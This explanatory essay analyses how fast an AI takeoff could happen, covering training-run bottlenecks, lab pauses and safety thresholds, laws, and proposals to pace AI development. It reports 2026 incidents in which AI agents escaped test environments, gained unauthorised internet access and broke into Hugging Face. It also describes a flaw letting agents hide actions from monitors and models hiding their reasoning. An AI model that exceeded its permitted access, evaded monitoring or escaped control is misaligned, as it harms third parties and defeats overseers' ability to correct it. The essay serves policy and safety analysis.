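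Research may also take some minimum time, because people or AI systems have to solve some problems in order. According to *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), truly new ideas come one after another, so a million extra copies of a model wouldn't produce them any sooner. But a model that thought a hundred times as fast as a person could get through a year of such thinking in less than four days. If the year's work also included ten week-long experiments that had to run one after another, the model would still have to wait ten weeks for them.

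Testing and approval differ from the other steps because people can decide how long they take. A company could require a month of checks before letting a new model do research, but a company in a race could skip them.

### Ways around long training runs

A developer can use better algorithms to make training faster instead of making the model smarter. If an improvement halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, the developer can train a model to that level in half the time, provided it can spread the work efficiently over its chips.

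Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much retraining would delay the acceleration. Without retraining, software has to double in quality about five times before its rate of progress doubles. Retraining raises that to six, because one more doubling is needed to keep training in step with progress. This delays the acceleration by about 20 percent but doesn't stop it. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, the company needs two, so the delay is proportionally larger.

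The note also describes a simple simulation in which retraining causes a much longer delay. The simulation starts with fully automated research and software that doubles in efficiency about every month, roughly ten times today's pace. The table shows how many months software then takes to reach infinite quality.

| Doublings of quality needed to double the pace | No retraining | 30-day training run at the start | 100-day training run at the start |
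|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The central estimates that Chan and colleagues use imply about 2.6 doublings, which is closest to the middle row.

The simulation gives longer delays because research becomes fully automated while training still takes 30 or 100 days. The 20 percent estimate is based on the assumption that companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. Retraining would therefore be a bigger obstacle if automation came suddenly. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months unless training runs become shorter beforehand or companies can greatly improve models without retraining them.

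The simulated dates for infinite quality aren't realistic, because the calculation models retraining as continuous, with no minimum generation time, and so allows the vertical rise that Ord considers very unlikely. The comparison between columns is more useful than the dates.

#### Improving the same model repeatedly

A company could also avoid new training runs for a while by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, better tools and more efficient ways to run it. Forethought's simulation leaves out these gains, which the note says could allow a very fast takeoff.

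Nobody knows how much more useful for research a company could make a model without a new training run. If the gain were a thousandfold, the three-month wait for the next run would hardly matter at first, but if it were only fourfold, progress would soon have to wait for that run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow steps like training would limit an explosion.

Frequent releases don't settle how abrupt the acceleration could be, because the generation time, from a new training method to a finished model, can be much longer than the gap between releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than three months apart. But a company that started a three-month training run every month could release a new model every month, even though each new training method would still take at least three months to reach a finished model.

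### Which kinds of hard takeoff remain possible

AI progress has already sped up without a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. This happened before AI systems did much of the work in AI research.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, may have been a small jump. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts its score on Anthropic's version of the index about 8 points above that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. At the earlier rate of about 15.5 points a year, that gain would have taken six months, so the model arrived about four months early.

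Anthropic estimates that the slope increased by a factor of 1.86 to 4.28, depending on which earlier model marks the start of the new trend. The higher figure starts the trend only two months before Mythos Preview, so it depends heavily on that one model. Anthropic adds that the jump may be temporary, because Mythos Preview seems to belong to a new, larger class of model, and that its internal benchmarks may overstate the abilities of its own systems.

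Much larger jumps remain possible, partly because training runs are long. If progress became ten times as fast but each generation still took three months, every new model would contain thirty months of progress at today's pace. Long generation times therefore prevent capability from rising instantly but make each jump larger. Even if a worse version of any technology usually comes first, that version might be only three months older than its successor and thirty months behind it in capability.

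A vertical rise has the least support, because it would require generation times to shrink towards zero. People can fear a hard takeoff without expecting a vertical rise, as long as they expect years of progress to arrive within months, and none of the evidence on generation times rules this out. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord said that automated research probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, because growing complexity might flatten progress. He still considered an explosion credible, and thought even a temporary burst of five years' progress in one year would be dangerous.

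A takeoff of six months, as Christiano predicts, is harder to reconcile with the length of training runs. His forecast implies about thirteen doublings of efficiency. Only two three-month training runs fit into six months, so each new model would have to be about 90 times as efficient as the one before. With month-long runs, each of six models would need a gain of about 4.5 times. AI systems could discover better algorithms without waiting for a new model, but a superintelligence that used those algorithms would still have to be trained. Six months therefore seems possible only if training runs become much shorter or post-training can provide much of the gain. A takeoff of about a year would depend less on either, since each of four three-month runs would need a gain of only about 9.5 times.

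## Whether labs and governments could respond in time

If a takeoff lasted a year, companies and governments would have that long to notice that progress was speeding up, decide what to do, and get every serious competitor to go along. Several smaller emergencies in 2026 show how long these steps take now.

### Noticing the problem

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented of these emergencies. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, during training. An internal team noticed before the end of the month, but the people who led the later security response didn't know how much it mattered. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff investigated and decided the test could continue.

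In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI rebuilt the affected system. By the day it finished, the agents were back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI got the alert that finally led it to investigate. It connected its agents to the intrusion the next day and told the public on 21 July.

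OpenAI took 54 days after the first unauthorised access to respond seriously, and only two more to disclose what had happened. Most of the delay came before anyone in charge understood the problem. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is today, 54 days would bring about as much progress as a year and a half does now.

Some of this delay was avoidable. OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of 30 minutes for issuing an alert. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that the most serious alerts are false alarms. If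 they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

An hour would be a good response time even in a hard takeoff. But that time applies only to behaviour the monitor detects, and people still have to make the right decision, which they didn't in June. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) says OpenAI has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

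A monitor like this also wouldn't detect an intelligence explosion. Agents could speed up research tenfold while doing exactly what the company asked, so no alert would go off. Someone would have to measure the pace of research to notice the acceleration.

### Stopping work

Anthropic and OpenAI were both willing to stop some of their work once they saw a problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's posts describe most of the pauses below.

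| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the environments in which it trains models | About a month, from April |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Several weeks, ending by 31 August |
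| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI's August pause in AI training lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls it the first time OpenAI had stopped any part of AI development over safety. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes the delay to Anthropic's next model.

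These pauses delayed the companies' work and cost them money, and no law required them. But they were short, and none stopped all research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says smaller-scale research will continue during the six-week delay and make up for some of the lost time. He attributes the delay to a higher safety standard for the next model, not to an incident, and says Anthropic will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January.

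A two-week pause can be long enough to close known security holes, but it is much too short to solve alignment or to prepare most of the safety practices that Clymer and colleagues think would take over two years. Even security can take longer than a few weeks. In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, for which it reassigned about 150 product engineers to help with security, reliability and privacy. Most teams didn't meet their targets until early summer.

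OpenAI's first round of repairs also didn't prevent another incident. About three weeks after the company restarted its largest training run, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, which led to the 11-day pause.

### What the labs promised in advance

A company could save time in an emergency by deciding beforehand what would make it stop. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. At Critical, OpenAI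 is supposed to halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

OpenAI is probably at or near the High threshold, which closely resembles the question in its internal poll, where nearly all the researchers preferred the newest model to a mid-career engineer. The second test for Critical, progress at five times the 2024 pace, would give a very late warning. If OpenAI waited four months to confirm the faster pace, it would make as much progress in that time as in 20 months at the 2024 pace. The test for a superhuman researcher could give an earlier warning, but only if the company could recognise such a researcher.

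An OpenAI model, Astra, has already crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI said that Astra might have reached that level. On 28 August, it restarted the large training run because it judged that its safeguards were now sufficient. It confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra had reached the threshold, and began releasing the model the same week.

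So the threshold led to stronger safeguards, but it delayed parts of the work by only a few weeks. OpenAI itself also decided when the model had crossed the threshold and when the safeguards were good enough. The company said in August that it would revise the framework, so its self-improvement thresholds may change.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the 2025 versions, one threshold was AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A higher one was AI that could produce, in one year, about two years of progress at the average pace from 2018 to 2024. The rough doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic is close to the higher threshold, although METR may have used a different baseline.

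Anthropic had also promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic weakened this promise in February 2026. The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

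This argument makes sense for a single company, especially one that thinks it is more careful than its rivals. But every company can use it, and it gives them the least reason to stop when the race is close, which is also when they are most tempted to cut testing short. Anthropic has still paused parts of its work several times since February. It seems willing to accept delays of a few weeks without a binding promise, but it hasn't yet faced a choice that would clearly mean losing its place at the frontier.

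### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began to apply a year later, more than four years after the proposal. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. But the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

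American states have moved faster. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which regulates developers of frontier models. The governor signed it that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, about eighteen months after the vote. California's SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it in September 2025, though he had vetoed a broader bill the year before.

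Even the quicker of these laws would be slow compared with a six-month takeoff. The laws also may not cover the right models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not reach the model that did most of the hacking, which OpenAI built for internal research and never meant to release. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI used for research inside a company or don't specify what the company has to measure.

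Officials can act faster under powers they already have. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face incident around five weeks after the company disclosed it. But the power to demand documents after a break-in doesn't necessarily let officials stop a training run, and during a takeoff they would need to be able to do that on the day they discovered the problem.

### Whether warnings prompt enough action

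The most hopeful lesson from 2026 is that a fairly small disaster led to real changes. OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and it found three cases where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity more broadly and told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Without the break-in, many of these cases might have gone unnoticed.

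Anthropic also found evidence about the cause by deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments that let models cheat. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, much as OpenAI's agents had done. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations. This suggests that developers can prevent some dangerous behaviour by fixing flawed training tasks, which is much easier than understanding all of a model's goals.

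But fixing them is harder in practice. During its month-long freeze in April, Anthropic found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using. Its automated monitors had flagged some flawed environments earlier, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. The company then missed serious misalignment in finished models, and it acknowledges that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

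Developers also can't count on future warnings being this obvious. OpenAI's agents were so active that they knocked out a service the company relied on. A more capable system that was trying to avoid attention might behave well until it no longer needed to, in which case the first clear warning would come too late.

### AI that speeds up safety work

AI could also speed up the response, since systems that can automate capabilities research should be able to do some safety research too. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, a team of Claude agents did far better than two people, though the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. During the September pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, and the company fixed these flaws before it resumed training.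 OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

Using AI to speed up safety research will help enough only if safety research speeds up about as much as the rest of AI research. Suppose AI makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research five times as fast. Developers would learn more about safety each month than they do today, but they would do only half as much safety work for each new generation of models.

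Safety research may fall behind because AI agents do best where a computer can check the answer, and it is easier to check that a model has become better at mathematics than that it has become more trustworthy. Security is probably the most promising area for automation, because an agent's escape clearly shows that the defences don't work. Even there, defences that appear to hold may be inadequate, since the agent might not have tried its hardest to escape.

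Monitoring also gets harder as models improve. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's own report on GPT-6 Astra as evidence that this has happened in recent generations. A monitor that checks a model's reasoning stops being useful if the model no longer writes that reasoning down, or if the text is misleading. Anthropic tries not to train on its models' reasoning because doing so could teach them to hide it, but it found that it had accidentally trained on the reasoning in a fraction of its training runs.

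A company could use one AI to monitor another, but then it has to trust the monitor. If both models came from the same flawed training, they might misbehave in the same ways. A different or older model would be more independent, but it might be unable to interpret what a much smarter system was doing.

### How quickly harm could follow

Cyberattacks would leave people less time to respond than damage that required an AI to wait for new factories. OpenAI's agents found exposed Hugging Face credentials and had extensive access to Hugging Face's systems about two days later. Hugging Face limited the damage partly because its own AI agents helped detect and stop the intrusion. This is encouraging for well-defended companies, but a hospital with old software and two IT staff would be in a worse position.

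In November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had discovered a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards intended to protect people's privacy for decades, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so nobody can use it yet, and cryptographers set up an emergency group to review it. In this case the physical bottleneck worked as optimists would hope. But if better algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of a thousand, replacing the encryption in banks, phones and government systems would still take years.

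### Proposals for buying time

Several groups want governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development before the need arises. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter that AI company employees signed in July, asks for help in developing the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. The signatories include Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the labs to start designing these tools even before the government gets involved.

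In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace.

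By the end of November, Amodei had concluded that voluntary measures weren't enough. In a second essay, he called on Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the labs, and to let the government block dangerous training runs or releases. He also proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

This waiting period would set a minimum time between generations of models. Suppose a company had shortened its training runs to a month, so that it could produce six generations in six months. With a 60-day wait after each run, each generation would take three months, and the company could produce only two. That would make a six-month takeoff much harder to achieve. The company could still use its older models for research while it waited, and it might keep improving them through post-training. A law would therefore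 have to specify how much a company could change a model before it counted as a new one.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing shared limits instead on how much smarter than humans an AI may become. Developers could raise these limits only after proving that their safeguards work. Altman and Brockman warn that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A limit on capability would address the danger more directly than a waiting period, but it would be harder to enforce. Somebody would have to measure how smart a system is, and in March METR was already struggling to measure the length of the tasks that the best models could complete.

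Chan and colleagues propose measures that governments could prepare before deciding whether a slowdown is necessary. The first is to require frontier companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. These figures would help outsiders judge whether an explosion had begun. Independent auditors could also test systems before companies used them internally, or work inside the companies, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

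They also suggest ways to act on the results. A government could allow further automation only with adequate safeguards, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. It could agree with data centre operators on how to pause particular research projects in an emergency. Governments could also rehearse a takeoff in war games, share information about incidents, and work on ways to verify that everyone is keeping an agreement.

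Emergency plans would cover large job losses, international crises and loss of control. Officials can't plan exactly what to do about a system nobody has seen, but they can decide in advance who has the authority to stop a training run and whom that person has to call. OpenAI did something similar after July, setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. If officials had to debate those questions during a six-month takeoff, they would use up much of the available time before anyone acted.

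### Objections to slowing down

The most direct harm from a slowdown is that people would have to wait for AI's benefits. If AI were about to find a cure for a disease that kills half a million people a year, a six-month pause could lead to 250,000 deaths. But if the same pause lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives on average, counting only people alive today. Someone who thinks a pause would reduce the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would expect it to save only 80,000 lives, and could reasonably oppose it. The decision depends on how likely a takeoff is to go wrong and how much the extra time would help.

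Governments could also abuse the power to slow AI down. Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed system could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. Narrow powers, independent inspectors and rules that apply equally to all frontier companies would reduce this danger, though they might make it harder to act quickly. Doing nothing carries a similar risk, because one company could win the race and escape the usual checks on its power.

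David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He says the big labs can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while businesses that build many small custom models can't. The suspicion is understandable, since Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay. But the objection is weaker against rules that apply only to the most capable systems, where Chan and colleagues think strong requirements are most justified. Such rules wouldn't cover the smaller models that people can download and modify, which also worry safety advocates.

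Some critics think the labs' proposals don't go far enough. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic tries to set a good example while racing to build superintelligence, and so encourages others to join the race. He considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". Some employees seem to agree. Ya Libnan reports that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones.

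Competition is the hardest obstacle to remove. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors, and a country that does so may lose its lead over a rival. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists both kinds of competition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, along with the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. The White House doesn't want the United States to lose its edge over China. In late September, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News).

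On 29 September, the leading American labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. By 30 November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Very few laws pass in eleven weeks, but that is nearly half of the six months in which Christiano thinks automated research could produce superintelligence.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for a global pact to keep AI under human control, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, has endorsed the idea. Other governments could act without the United States, but a pact it refused to join would have little power over the labs where a takeoff seems most likely to begin, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies.
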